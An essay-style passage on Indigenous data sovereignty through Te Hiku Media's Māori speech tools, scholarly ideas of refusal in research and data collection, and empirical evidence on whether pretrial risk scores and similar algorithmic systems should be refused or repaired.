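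The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, supports claims to Indigenous data sovereignty by affirming Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. In New Zealand, the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 upholds Māori authority over *taonga*, or treasures, and many Māori leaders now count data among these. But no statute there establishes Māori data sovereignty, and the Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

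Data sovereignty can mean having more data as well as sharing less. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, and tribes had struggled to get the information they needed from government. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a tribal data platform called Te Whata gave tribes vaccination rates for small areas, which they used to decide where to send their outreach workers.

### Te Hiku Media

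Te Hiku Media belongs to five tribes of the Far North and began as a radio station in 1990. By 2013 it had decades of recordings on cassettes, and its elders agreed that members of the tribes, most of whom live elsewhere, should be able to hear them online. Lee explains in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that the organisation avoided the big video and audio platforms because their terms would have given the platforms rights over the material. It built its own platform, which about 20 Māori radio stations now use. The archive includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century.

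Transcribing recordings by hand was too slow for Te Hiku. Training software to do it required speech paired with the correct text, so the organisation asked the public to read phrases aloud. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku then worked with Dragonfly Data Science, a local company, to make Kaituhi, an automatic transcription service that Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes as the first of its kind.

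Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes Te Hiku as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings rather than claiming to own them, and sets out a Kaitiakitanga ("guardianship") licence. Under the licence, Māori custom governs the data and any tools made from it, and the benefits go back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku decided against releasing everything as open source because most Māori lack the money and equipment to exploit free data, while large companies have plenty of both. Developers who want to use its speech software in their own programs must sign a binding agreement that, according to Kukutai, prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech.

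A New Zealand government innovation lab made Te Hiku's licence the default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data, thinks discussions of data sovereignty have relied too much on European ideas of property, and has proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's.

The licence binds only the people who agree to it. This is a serious weakness, because a company can gather Māori speech from public websites without agreeing to anything. Kukutai concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves. Guardianship also depends on trust in the guardian. Trustees represent the five tribes, but people from other tribes who contributed their voices to the project have to rely on Te Hiku's judgement about who may use them.

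### How well the software works

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of differences between the software's transcript and a correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct version. Lee gives Te Hiku's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. If these figures are word error rates subtracted from 100, a ten-minute interview of 1,200 words would contain about 96 errors in Māori, or 216 in mixed speech. Such a transcript is good enough for searching an archive, but someone would need to correct it before quoting an elder. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) gives an error rate of 9.3% for an OpenAI model, Whisper large-v3, in English. The recordings were different, so the comparison is rough, but Te Hiku seems to have brought Māori close to the accuracy OpenAI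 had reached in English.

MBIE's *Data Science platform*, a page from the New Zealand ministry that funds the work, includes Te Hiku's report that its 2023 bilingual model was "at least 50% more accurate" than models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI. This could mean that it made half as many errors, or that it got 92 words in a hundred right where a rival got about 61. Either would be a large lead. A year later Te Hiku reported that it was still ahead. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that the global companies had no proficient Māori speakers working on their tools.

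Those comparisons don't establish who leads in late 2026, because commercial models have improved greatly since then. Te Hiku has continued its own work, and in 2025 it was a partner in a pronunciation coach described in the University of Auckland's *Technologies a boost for te reo Māori learning* (2025). At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng took a similar approach when they built a synthetic voice for one Māori dialect. Glasswings' *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) quotes an account of the rule they worked under, that the dialect's speakers must own the voice and everything used to make it.

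### Resistance technologies

In *Resistance Technologies*, computer scientists Ben Guirat and Mühlberg (2025) doubt that communities should build substitutes for commercial products. They argue that ethical alternatives usually fail because they can't compete with companies that exploit workers and natural resources. If an alternative does succeed, a larger company may buy it and shut it down. They think design justice helps engineers decide how and why to build, but not what to build. They propose building technology that people will need in climate disasters, wars and other crises, and that doesn't have to win customers.

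They illustrate the need with improvised tools. Protesters in Hong Kong used Bridgefy, an app that works without the internet by passing messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth. However, attackers could read the messages, impersonate users and track their movements. Ukraine's army and government came to depend on Starlink, a satellite service under Elon Musk's control. In Gaza, an Egyptian organisation restored connections during blackouts by sending people activation codes for mobile service one at a time, but it could not keep this up on a large scale.

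Ben Guirat and Mühlberg want designers to learn from past crises, plan for communities instead of lone survivors, and avoid both central control and services that a large company could withdraw. They treat privacy as essential and want designers to prevent "function creep", in which a system acquires a new purpose. A car park's payment records, for example, could show how often someone visits a hospital.

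TXTMob would meet only some of these conditions. It was useful in a crisis and did not depend on the market, but the phone companies could have cut it off. Te Hiku's software performs a commercial function, so it is closer to the alternatives that Ben Guirat and Mühlberg expect to fail. It has lasted partly because there was little competition for Māori speakers when it began, and because Te Hiku belongs to five tribes and has no investors looking for a buyer. That suggests the form of ownership matters as much as the kind of product. Ben Guirat and Mühlberg want secure systems to be ready before a crisis, which would take years of skilled work, and they don't explain who would pay for it.

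### Money, upkeep and other people's chips

The state has been Te Hiku's main source of money for AI. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’* reports that the ministry awarded it NZ$13 million over seven years for Papa Reo, a project to build language tools for Māori and then for other languages with little data. That is about NZ$1.9 million a year, modest for a technology company but far more than most community groups have. The ministry's funding runs to 2027. Grants from other public bodies helped pay for the first transcription project and a pronunciation app.

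Te Hiku's broadcasting also relies on public money. In October 2025, *Te Karere funding slashed* (Te Ao Māori News, 2025) listed up to NZ$850,000 for Te Hiku's regional news, in a funding round that made cuts elsewhere. In May 2026, the government promised Māori broadcasting another NZ$48 million over four years, but Te Māngai Pāho (2026), the agency that distributes such money, said it remained under pressure. New Zealand governments suppressed the Māori language for decades, so depending on one to revive it is uncomfortable. If the grants stopped, Te Hiku would keep the recordings but have trouble paying people to update the software.

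Upkeep is easy to overlook because new inventions get most of the attention. Costanza-Chock describes Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that ran and repaired email accounts, mailing lists and websites for thousands of activists for more than a decade. A speech model needs similar maintenance, plus retraining as the language changes. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, published conditions for work on archive recordings that include a review of how well the transcription tools handle dialects and names no longer in use.

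Te Hiku also relies on large firms, though more for some parts of its system than for others.

| Part of the system | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Recordings | Te Hiku, as guardian |
| Speech models and access to them | Te Hiku, through its licences |
| Platform for the archive | Te Hiku and the other Māori stations |
| Computers | Te Hiku, which has eight Nvidia processors in Kaitāia |
| Design and supply of new processors | Nvidia |
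| Software used to build the models | Nvidia, which releases it as open source |
| Distribution of the iPhone app | Apple |

Eglash and Bennett (2026), whose projects include AI for community-based economies in Detroit, argue in *Decolonial AI* for "full stack decolonization" because companies extract value at every layer, from infrastructure to algorithms. Hardly anyone could afford this, and Fortune (2026) observes that even most countries will never own every layer of an advanced AI system. In *Sovereign AI*, Barraclough (2026) offers a more attainable standard, under which tribes and other communities can have sovereignty while choosing to depend on outside suppliers.

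Community projects differ in how much a supplier could take away from them. Nvidia could refuse to sell Te Hiku new processors, but the ones Te Hiku has would keep working, and Nvidia has no right to the recordings. BizChat is more exposed because it sends every request to OpenAI's models. A community with a small budget probably gains most from controlling its data first, then the models trained on it, and renting or buying the rest.

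Large companies may still overtake Te Hiku on quality. A learner who wants a quick transcription will probably use whichever tool makes fewer mistakes, and may not care who owns it. But someone responsible for an elder's recordings has a reason to accept a few more errors from Te Hiku's tool. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig warns that when Māori give their data to companies that "don't care about us", its value leaves the community.

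## What refusal means

When Te Hiku Media kept its recordings away from the big platforms, it was deciding what Māori would share with outsiders, and on whose terms. The academic idea of refusal grew out of a similar question in a Mohawk community in Canada. Other writers have since applied it to blood samples, photographs, risk scores and generative AI.

### A Mohawk community and its anthropologist

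In *On Ethnographic Refusal*, Audra Simpson (2007) describes how the people of Kahnawake, a Mohawk reserve in southern Quebec, have refused the authority of the Canadian state "at almost every turn". They insist on their own rights when guards stop them at the US border, and some Mohawks won't travel on a Canadian passport because they don't accept that they are Canadian.

Simpson, an anthropologist who belongs to the Kahnawake community, was studying a dispute over its membership. For over a century, Canada's Indian Act took legal status away from Indian women who married non-Indian men and gave it to white women who married Indian men. In the 1980s Canada restored the women's status and let each reserve write its own membership rules. Kahnawake wrote a code that required half of a person's ancestry to be Indian. The code defied Canadian norms, but it also shut out people who had always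 lived there. Kahnawake later replaced it with one based on lineage.

Simpson interviewed a man who had lived on the reserve all his life but was not on the list. He called himself a citizen of Kahnawake but not a member. When she asked about the change in the law, he kept answering that "no one seems to know". Simpson knew his circumstances, and he knew that she did. She took him to mean that they should leave the subject there, and she left his circumstances and her own out of the article.

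Anthropologists had a poor record with such details. Simpson, in *Consent's Revenge*, describes kinship charts and clan units as tools that made colonised peoples look orderly and governable. When deciding what to publish, she therefore asked not only whether it would harm the people she interviewed, but also who would benefit and whether she could write it "and still come home". She stopped when the material would neither help Mohawk sovereignty nor improve on the crude picture of the Iroquois, the confederacy to which the Mohawks belong.

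Simpson acknowledges that some liberal thinkers find limits like these dangerous. Readers can't judge what she left out, and the people a community excludes may not share its interest in silence. The man the code excluded thought it unfair and said he would like to know more. But Simpson printed his complaint, including his objection that he could never run for the council.

*The ruse of consent and the anatomy of 'refusal'* (Simpson, 2017) presents refusal as an alternative to the politics of recognition, in which Indigenous people ask the state to acknowledge them. Anyone who asks for recognition accepts that the state is entitled to grant it. In this original sense, refusing means denying that the other party had the authority to ask.

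### Refusing research

In *R-Words*, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang (2014) draw on Simpson's article to advise social scientists in general. They argue that researchers invite marginalised people to speak, but only about their pain. They add that universities don't deserve some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be what a situation needs.

One of Tuck and Yang's examples is the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, whose members gave blood to an Arizona State University researcher for work on diabetes. She and her students also used it, without permission, to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins, and some findings contradicted the tribe's account of its claim to its land. More than two dozen publications drew on the samples, and the tribe eventually won a settlement. Tuck and Yang don't think an honest consent form would have been enough, because a form deals only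 with individuals. They apply this objection to family stories as well as DNA, and Kukutai makes the same objection to privacy law.

They consider research pointless when a researcher already knows what she wants to conclude, or when her audience has stopped listening. In those cases, a poster or a letter might do more. They also doubt that participation solves the problem, which is a difficulty for design justice because it relies on participation. In many participatory projects, they say, young people and residents have ended up collecting stories of their own losses.

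Refusal can also change what researchers study. The artist Ken Gonzales-Day removed the victim and the rope from old photographs of lynchings, so that viewers see the crowd. A researcher who took the same approach to risk scores would study the courts that buy them instead of the defendants.

Tuck and Yang go too far when they call social science "nothing less and nothing more" than settler colonial knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves a society built on taken Indigenous land. The volunteers who count feminicides in Latin America use the methods of social science against governments. Tuck and Yang themselves want researchers to use those methods to study powerful institutions, which implies that the methods can serve other people too.

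### Informed refusal

Informed consent requires doctors and researchers to explain a procedure before a person agrees to it. In *Informed Refusal*, Ruha Benjamin (2016) considers people who understand the procedure and refuse it. She argues that institutions should allow for refusal, because patients and research subjects are under pressure to defer to experts.

In 2010 an international team published the genomes of Archbishop Desmond Tutu and four Khoisan people from southern Africa. Ethics boards at three universities had approved the study, and the participants had consented in writing or on video. At a public meeting in Namibia, a San person asked why the researchers had bypassed the community's councils. One of the researchers replied that they had followed the consent procedure. San leaders also objected to the label "hunter-gatherers" and to the team asking people with little schooling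 to approve a complex project without help.

At a workshop in 2013, several San council members asked whether their people could train at the university, so that they could contribute to the genetic research and question it. They were not rejecting genetics. Benjamin describes an informed refusal as "seeded with a vision of what can and should be". She also warns against treating resistance as good in itself, and points out that people can refuse only what somebody has offered them. For example, a patient whom no clinic will treat cannot refuse treatment.

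### Pairing a no with a yes

In August 2019, ten scholars, including Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a critic of fairness research, met at the University of Michigan and began the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, 2019). Each of its 32 clauses pairs a refusal with a commitment. For example, the *Manifest-No* refuses using data about people indefinitely and commits to laying data "to rest" when it no longer serves the people it describes. It also refuses work about minoritised people and commits to working with and for them.

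Some of these promises are more useful than others. An engineer could keep the promise about perpetual use by setting a deletion date. The *Manifest-No* also commits to "radical disruption for social transformation", but nobody could check whether this had happened.

Seeta Peña Gangadharan, who worked on Our Data Bodies, argues that when marginalised people refuse technologies, "they imagine new ways of being and relating to one another" (quoted in Zong, 2024, *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis*). Computer scientists, by contrast, often assume that non-users will become users once the product improves. Gangadharan's claim is surely true of some people, but others delete an app just because they find it annoying.

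In *Refusal in Data Ethics*, written for engineers and quantitative researchers, Barabas (2022) distinguishes "refusal as resistance" from "refusal as re-centering the margins" and regards them as complementary. For Barabas, refusal includes rejecting a data project's categories and its definition of the problem. In *Evaluating Refusal*, Abramovich and Ma (2024) explain re-centering as turning scrutiny on powerful institutions and using technical work to support criticisms that affected people are already making.

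Suppose a court asks a data scientist to predict which defendants will miss their hearings. She resists if she rejects the question because it treats a missed hearing as a trait of the defendant. She re-centres the margins if she then works for a group of defendants' families, who say judges jail people for being poor, and counts how many people are in jail because they can't pay bail.

Abramovich and Ma go further and want technologists to trust such criticisms without an empirical test. This is a good rule for deciding what to investigate but a poor one for settling a disputed fact, since even Collins thought that every group's knowledge was partial.

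### Refusal as a form of design

The most systematic account of refusal is Zong and Matias's (2024) *Data Refusal From Below*, a framework for people whose data others collect. It takes the standpoint of those people instead of the institutions that want their compliance. Zong and Matias argue that "refusal is an act of design", using Herbert Simon's broad definition of design as planning how to change an existing situation into a preferred one. By this definition, a family working out how to keep its data from advertisers is designing, even though it makes no product and takes part in no design workshop.

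They describe refusals by four facets:

- Autonomy is how a refusal accounts for individual and collective interests.
- Time is whether it reacts to past harm or prevents future harm.
- Power is the extent to which it makes change possible.
- Cost is whether it can reduce or redistribute the penalties that refusers experience.

Three cases from Zong's dissertation show how widely refusals can differ. In January 2019, IBM released about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr for face recognition research, and many of the people in them were upset when they found out. IBM offered to remove pictures, but people had to find out on their own that they were included and then send IBM a copy of the exact image.

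The sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to hide her pregnancy from companies. She paid cash, built her own phone, kept family data on home servers and asked friends not to mention her children online. She and her family unfriended a relative who hadn't realised that companies could read private messages.

In 1998, First Nations organisations in Canada set out the OCAP principles, under which communities have ownership, control, access and possession of information about themselves. They were responding to a long history of abusive research, including nutrition experiments on Indigenous children. They then used the principles to design their own national health survey.

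| Case | Autonomy | Time | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking IBM to remove a photograph | Individual | Reactive | Little, since IBM's business stays the same | Low, in Zong's view |
| Vertesi hiding her pregnancy | One household | Preventive | Little outside the household | High, in money, time, skill and friendships |
| First Nations principles and survey | Collective | Reactive and preventive | High, since researchers and officials face new terms | High, but organisations share it |

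Some of these ratings are debatable. Zong rates the cost of the IBM request as low but also calls the procedure nearly impossible to complete, because a person would need a copy of every picture IBM held. The low rating may fit an attempt, but it doesn't fit a successful request. Power is also hard to rate until some time has passed. For example, some Canadian laws still conflict with the First Nations principles.

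The framework is probably most useful for planning. Zong describes an ideal refusal as one that is collective, preventive and powerful and places little burden on the people refusing, but he admits he can't say how to design one. All the cases he examined involved trade-offs.

### Acts that resemble refusal

People can use the facets to compare refusals, but they first have to decide which acts count. In the earlier example, an imaginary benefits agency uses a program that stops payments when claimants' records don't match. Claimants and others could respond in several ways, not all of which would be refusals.

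- Non-use is a fact about behaviour. One claimant may ignore the agency's app because she has no phone and another because he objects to it. The sociologist Sally Wyatt calls such people "have nots" and "want nots", and only the second claimant is refusing.
- Opting out means taking an exit that the agency provides, on its terms, while the program carries on for everyone else. It can be a trap. If people of colour withdraw their photographs from the data used to train face recognition, the software may get worse at telling them apart. If they leave them in, they improve a product that the company may sell to the police.
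- In a boycott, customers withhold their money until a seller gives way. Claimants have nothing to withhold, and the agency would save money if they stayed away.
- Sabotage means disabling the system, perhaps secretly or out of spite. It can also be a way of refusing openly, as with the Hong Kong protesters who sawed down lampposts that they thought might contain cameras, or the Luddites, who broke machines in English mills two centuries earlier.
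- A legal ban binds everyone, including claimants who liked the program, and legislators may pass one simply to save money. People who campaign for a ban are refusing, and the ban is what they hope to win.
- During a temporary pause, officials switch the program off for six months or until an audit is finished, and expect that it may return. People who refuse can set conditions too, as the San leaders did, but then they judge for themselves whether anyone has met them.

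DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, classify responses to algorithmic harm by how people use, shift or build power. This is sensible for a catalogue because it avoids deciding whether each response is a refusal. An argument about refusal has to make that distinction, because a claimant who has no phone has not expressed any objection to the agency's program.

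Developers use "refusal" in an unrelated sense, for a chatbot declining all or part of a user's request under rules set by the company. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social topics. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. Dai and colleagues note that critics of algorithms use the same word for resistance by marginalised communities.

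### Whether a silent no counts

Zong built software called Bartleby that told people on Twitter and Reddit that they had been part of a study and let them withdraw their data. Most never logged in. He couldn't distinguish people who had read the message and ignored it from people who had never seen it. Counting their silence as either refusal or consent would have attributed to them an opinion they hadn't expressed.

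Simpson's interviewee was in a different position because his listener understood what he was leaving out. Vertesi concealed her refusal from the companies it was aimed at, but she later published her reasons. Both were refusing by any reasonable definition, but it is hard for other people to know what to conclude from a silence that nobody explains.

Benjamin describes a case in which silence could have misled a clinic. Sethe Hart was raising a 15-year-old, Destiny, who had sickle cell disease. A lung specialist told Hart that Destiny would benefit from an inhaler. Hart decided they would walk every day instead, and predicted that the staff would credit the inhaler when Destiny's breathing improved. If she never told them, the clinic's records would wrongly show that the inhaler had worked. A private refusal may protect the person who makes it, but it gives an institution no reason to change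 and may leave it with false evidence.

Institutions still have duties to people who don't answer. Zong borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch between control over one's choices and freedom from being made to act against one's deepest commitments. A researcher can't respect a choice she never hears about, but she can avoid studies that would go against those commitments. She would have to guess what the commitments are, which is easier for a study that counts tweets than for one about religion.

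### Whether a refusal needs an alternative

Tuck and Yang say that refusal is more than a no, and the *Manifest-No* pairs each refusal with a commitment. Expecting everyone who refuses to offer an alternative could become unfair. A tenant who objects to a face scanner at the door shouldn't have to invent a better lock first, and landlords have more time and money to do that.

Zong (2025) argues in *Data Refusal in Conversation with List Projects 31* that people who refuse would always prefer something else, even if they don't know what it is. The tenant then doesn't have to know the alternative, but the idea of an alternative becomes almost meaningless, since anyone who dislikes anything would prefer something else.

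A more useful question is what happens if the refusal succeeds. The tenant will still have a key, so the old arrangement is a sufficient alternative. Destiny would still have had trouble breathing, so Hart did need a plan, and Benjamin's account doesn't establish whether walking was as good as the inhaler. Whether an act counts as refusal is a separate question from whether it is justified, since people can refuse clearly, for stated reasons, and be wrong.

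### Refusing a service one depends on

The hardest cases involve people who can't risk the consequences of refusing. The British border agency once ran a project that used genetic ancestry tests to screen asylum seekers. It encouraged caseworkers "to regard refusal to submit samples with suspicion", and applicants risked deportation. Airport face scans in the United States put similar pressure on travellers. When Zong was writing, citizens could decline them, though airlines often failed to say so, and non-citizens had no choice.

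Abramovich and Ma call such decisions "coerced choices". The *Manifest-No* also acknowledges that "Not everyone can safely refuse". A theory that treated only open defiance as admirable would mostly describe people with money and citizenship.

Others can sometimes refuse on behalf of those at risk. Refugee advocates and scientists publicly criticised the British project, and Benjamin calls their objections "second-hand refusals". She doesn't want to rely on them, because the people affected should be able to object in their own words. She would prefer institutions to hear from prospective subjects long before recruiting them and to support those who say no.

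For the disability claimants, this could mean that the earlier remedy, payment during a caseworker's check, would also cover anyone who withheld bank records. The agency could fairly reply that it has to check eligibility somehow. But it could let claimants refuse one method of checking without giving them a right to be paid with no check at all.

People can also make refusal easier for one another. Tor, a volunteer network, hides where internet traffic comes from by passing it through a chain of other people's computers. Each new participant makes the others harder to identify, and they never have to meet. Claimants can't hide from an agency that pays them, so they are more likely to need an organisation that can object on behalf of many people.

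### Whether the word covers too much

In his 2025 talk, Zong called refusal an "intentionally broad concept". His examples were a family using cash, a class action over face recognition, and the lampposts in Hong Kong. He thinks the breadth is necessary because organisations collect data in many areas of life, and people who object in one may not notice that they have something in common with people who object in another.

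A broad definition of refusal is useful for building a movement but less useful for testing claims about refusal. If the term covers lawsuits, cash payments and a new health survey, one success can make the whole category look effective. The First Nations survey has changed how researchers work in Canada, but that doesn't show that filling in IBM's form does any good. A class action for damages may not be a refusal, since the plaintiffs could take the money and leave the system running.

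Tuck and Yang wrote in 2014 that "all refusal is particular" and cautioned readers against borrowing Indigenous sovereignty as a metaphor. The Mohawks of Kahnawake refuse Canadian authority as a nation that governed itself before Canada existed. Someone who rejects a website's cookies has a fair complaint about privacy but is not claiming a right to self-government. Calling both acts refusal can exaggerate the importance of the cookie complaint and make the Mohawk claim sound like a consumer preference.

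Abramovich and Ma extend the term "refusal" again, to generative AI. They object that people who evaluate these systems assume development will continue, and they want evaluations to treat declining to use a system as a legitimate result. They concede that this could also hinder useful technology. Evaluators who followed this advice would still need to know who was refusing, what they were refusing and what they could lose by it.

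## The argument for refusing a system instead of repairing it

The case for ending a system instead of improving it rests on four premises, though critics rarely set out all of them:

1. Some systems harm people mainly through their purpose, not their errors.
2. Making such a system more accurate, or equally accurate for every group, leaves the harm in place or enlarges it.
3. The people who bear the harm should be able to stop the system.
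4. Whatever replaces it will be no worse.

Someone who accepts everything except the last premise might still keep a bad tool because they fear what judges or officials would do without it. Purpose and authority are mostly moral questions. Researchers can measure much of the rest, and have done so mainly in American bail courts and child protection agencies.

### Harm that comes from the purpose

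One way to test whether a system's purpose harms people is to imagine the system without errors. A perfect version of COMPAS, the score at the centre of the fairness dispute, would identify exactly the defendants whom police would later rearrest. A prison abolitionist would object to it as much as to the real one, and perhaps more, since judges would trust it.

Someone who accepts prisons could also object to risk scores. A risk score forecasts what will happen if the court does nothing, but Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that a judge needs to know what difference a decision would make. Some defendants will stay out of trouble whatever the judge does, and others will get into trouble regardless. Cash bail prevents a new arrest in some cases and provokes one in others. A perfect forecast would flag everyone who would get into trouble after release, including people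 for whom bail would change nothing. If bail would change nothing for 70 of 100 flagged defendants, imposing it on all 100 would burden those 70 with no gain in safety, even though every forecast was correct.

A system's purpose is harder to identify. Judges use risk scores in Kentucky, which wanted more people released before trial, and Virginia's legislature introduced a score in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. A jailer and a social worker can use the same prediction for different ends. A county can change a score's purpose by changing what happens to people with high scores, though critics sometimes write as if the software fixed that purpose.

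Some purposes do get built into a system, however. *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, treats design choices as policy decisions. Statisticians from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) worked on the audit, which HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) also describes. They objected that some of the tool's predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families, who can do nothing to remove them. A past event of that kind may predict future trouble quite accurately, so making the tool more accurate would not address the objection of a mother who has since changed her life.

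### When better software means more checks

Suppose a benefits agency uses software that wrongly flags 10% of the people it checks for fraud. Engineers improve it until the figure is 2%. The agency now trusts the flags and raises its checks from 1,000 people a year to 10,000. If 5% of the people it checks really are cheating, and the software finds them all both times, the results look like this:

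| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 (10%) | 200 (2%) |
| Rightly flagged | 50 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 67% | 29% |

An auditor would see a much better system because its error rate is one-fifth as high, but it searches the records of ten times as many people and wrongly flags 200 of them instead of 100, all of whom have to defend themselves. With the lower error rate, wrongful flags exceed the original 100 once the system makes more than 5,000 checks. Anyone who also thinks the penalties for fraud are unjust would count the rise in people rightly flagged, from 50 to 500, as a tenfold increase in harm.

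The example depends on the agency growing, which isn't always possible. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave some teams of child protection workers a risk score, and those teams investigated no more families overall than teams without it. Even with better software, an investigator still has to spend time visiting each family. Searching a database for one more face takes almost no time, which is why the improvements that followed *Gender Shades* could correct an insult to darker-skinned women and also make them easier to track.

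Measurement has reduced harm most clearly where a system hands out something people want. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked people by how much their care was likely to cost. Because less was spent on Black patients, the software scored them as healthier than white patients who were equally ill. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that they would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The researchers and the manufacturer tested a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A better ranking helped because the harm was being left out of a program that patients wanted.

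Repairing a system can make things worse when the system burdens the people it selects and costs little to expand, but critics who say that repair always does are mistaken.

### Who may stop a system

People affected by a system often disagree about it. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults called it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions. Some public defenders think risk scores can help replace a system that jails people for being poor, while others expect to win a fairer system without them.

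A campaign's leaders may also disagree with the people they claim to represent. Gallup asked Americans about policing in the summer of 2020, shortly after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd. Among Black respondents, 61% wanted police to spend as much time in their area as they already did, 20% wanted more and 19% wanted less. Gallup didn't ask about software that directs officers, and people can want patrols while rejecting that software. But the answers don't support the claim that Black residents as a group wanted the police to withdraw.

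Bail and child-welfare screening decisions also affect victims, such as a woman whose attacker was out on bail or a neglected child whose case a screener dismissed. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children whom the authorities confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Young children can't speak for themselves at a public meeting, and the parents who would normally speak for them are under suspicion. An organiser who consulted only investigated families would therefore decide the outcome by choosing whom to invite.

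Giving every affected person a veto would stop nearly every public service, while a simple majority could vote to put a minority under surveillance. A better rule would depend on what the system does to people. A person whom the state treats as a suspect without individual grounds has a claim that no majority can override, which is roughly how constitutional rights work. Where a system protects some affected people by burdening others, both groups should share the decision, including whether to end the system. This would give investigated parents much more power than they have now, but they would not decide alone.

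### Judges with and without risk scores

A court that drops a risk score still has to decide about each defendant. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that courts usually do so within a few minutes. The best-known evidence that software could do better is a simulation. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the fairness proofs, and three colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail records to predict which defendants would miss court or commit a crime if released.

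The researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the behavior of people released by lenient judges suggested how similar people jailed by stricter judges might have behaved. By following the algorithm, the city could have cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Racial disparities could have fallen as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review this research in *Man and Machine*, add that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

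The algorithm never decided a real case, and the effects are much smaller when judges see a score but may ignore it. After Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in 2011, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, the law professor Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept (2020).

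*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a prediction from the effect of the recommendation attached to it. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky's predictions stayed the same while the recommendations changed for some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that the recommendations protected judges from blame if a defendant later did something wrong. If so, a law telling judges to release most people might protect them just as well without any prediction.

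Randomised trials give the cleanest comparison of decisions made with and without a system. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly selected which of 1,891 cases came to a judge with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history. The judge agreed with its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the judge's decisions were no more accurate. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because they would have led to cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model used in place of the judge also did worse.

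Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. When the assessment recommended release without cash bail, judges still demanded cash in about 80% of cases if they couldn't see the assessment and about 72% if they could.

The assessment's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, but more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah, partly because each place has its own rule for turning scores into recommendations. Withdrawing the assessment would probably have made little difference in Dane County, but some defendants in Utah would have had to find bail money. A national campaign to abolish such tools could have either result, depending on the place.

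Judges also differ in how well they override algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a US city where judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the people it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) estimates that overrides led to an average of 2.4 more cases of misconduct per 100 people released. The weaker judges became stricter with everyone else after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

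Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. That helps the case for refusal, since a court loses little by dropping a tool its judges ignore. But it also means such tools probably do less damage than their critics fear.

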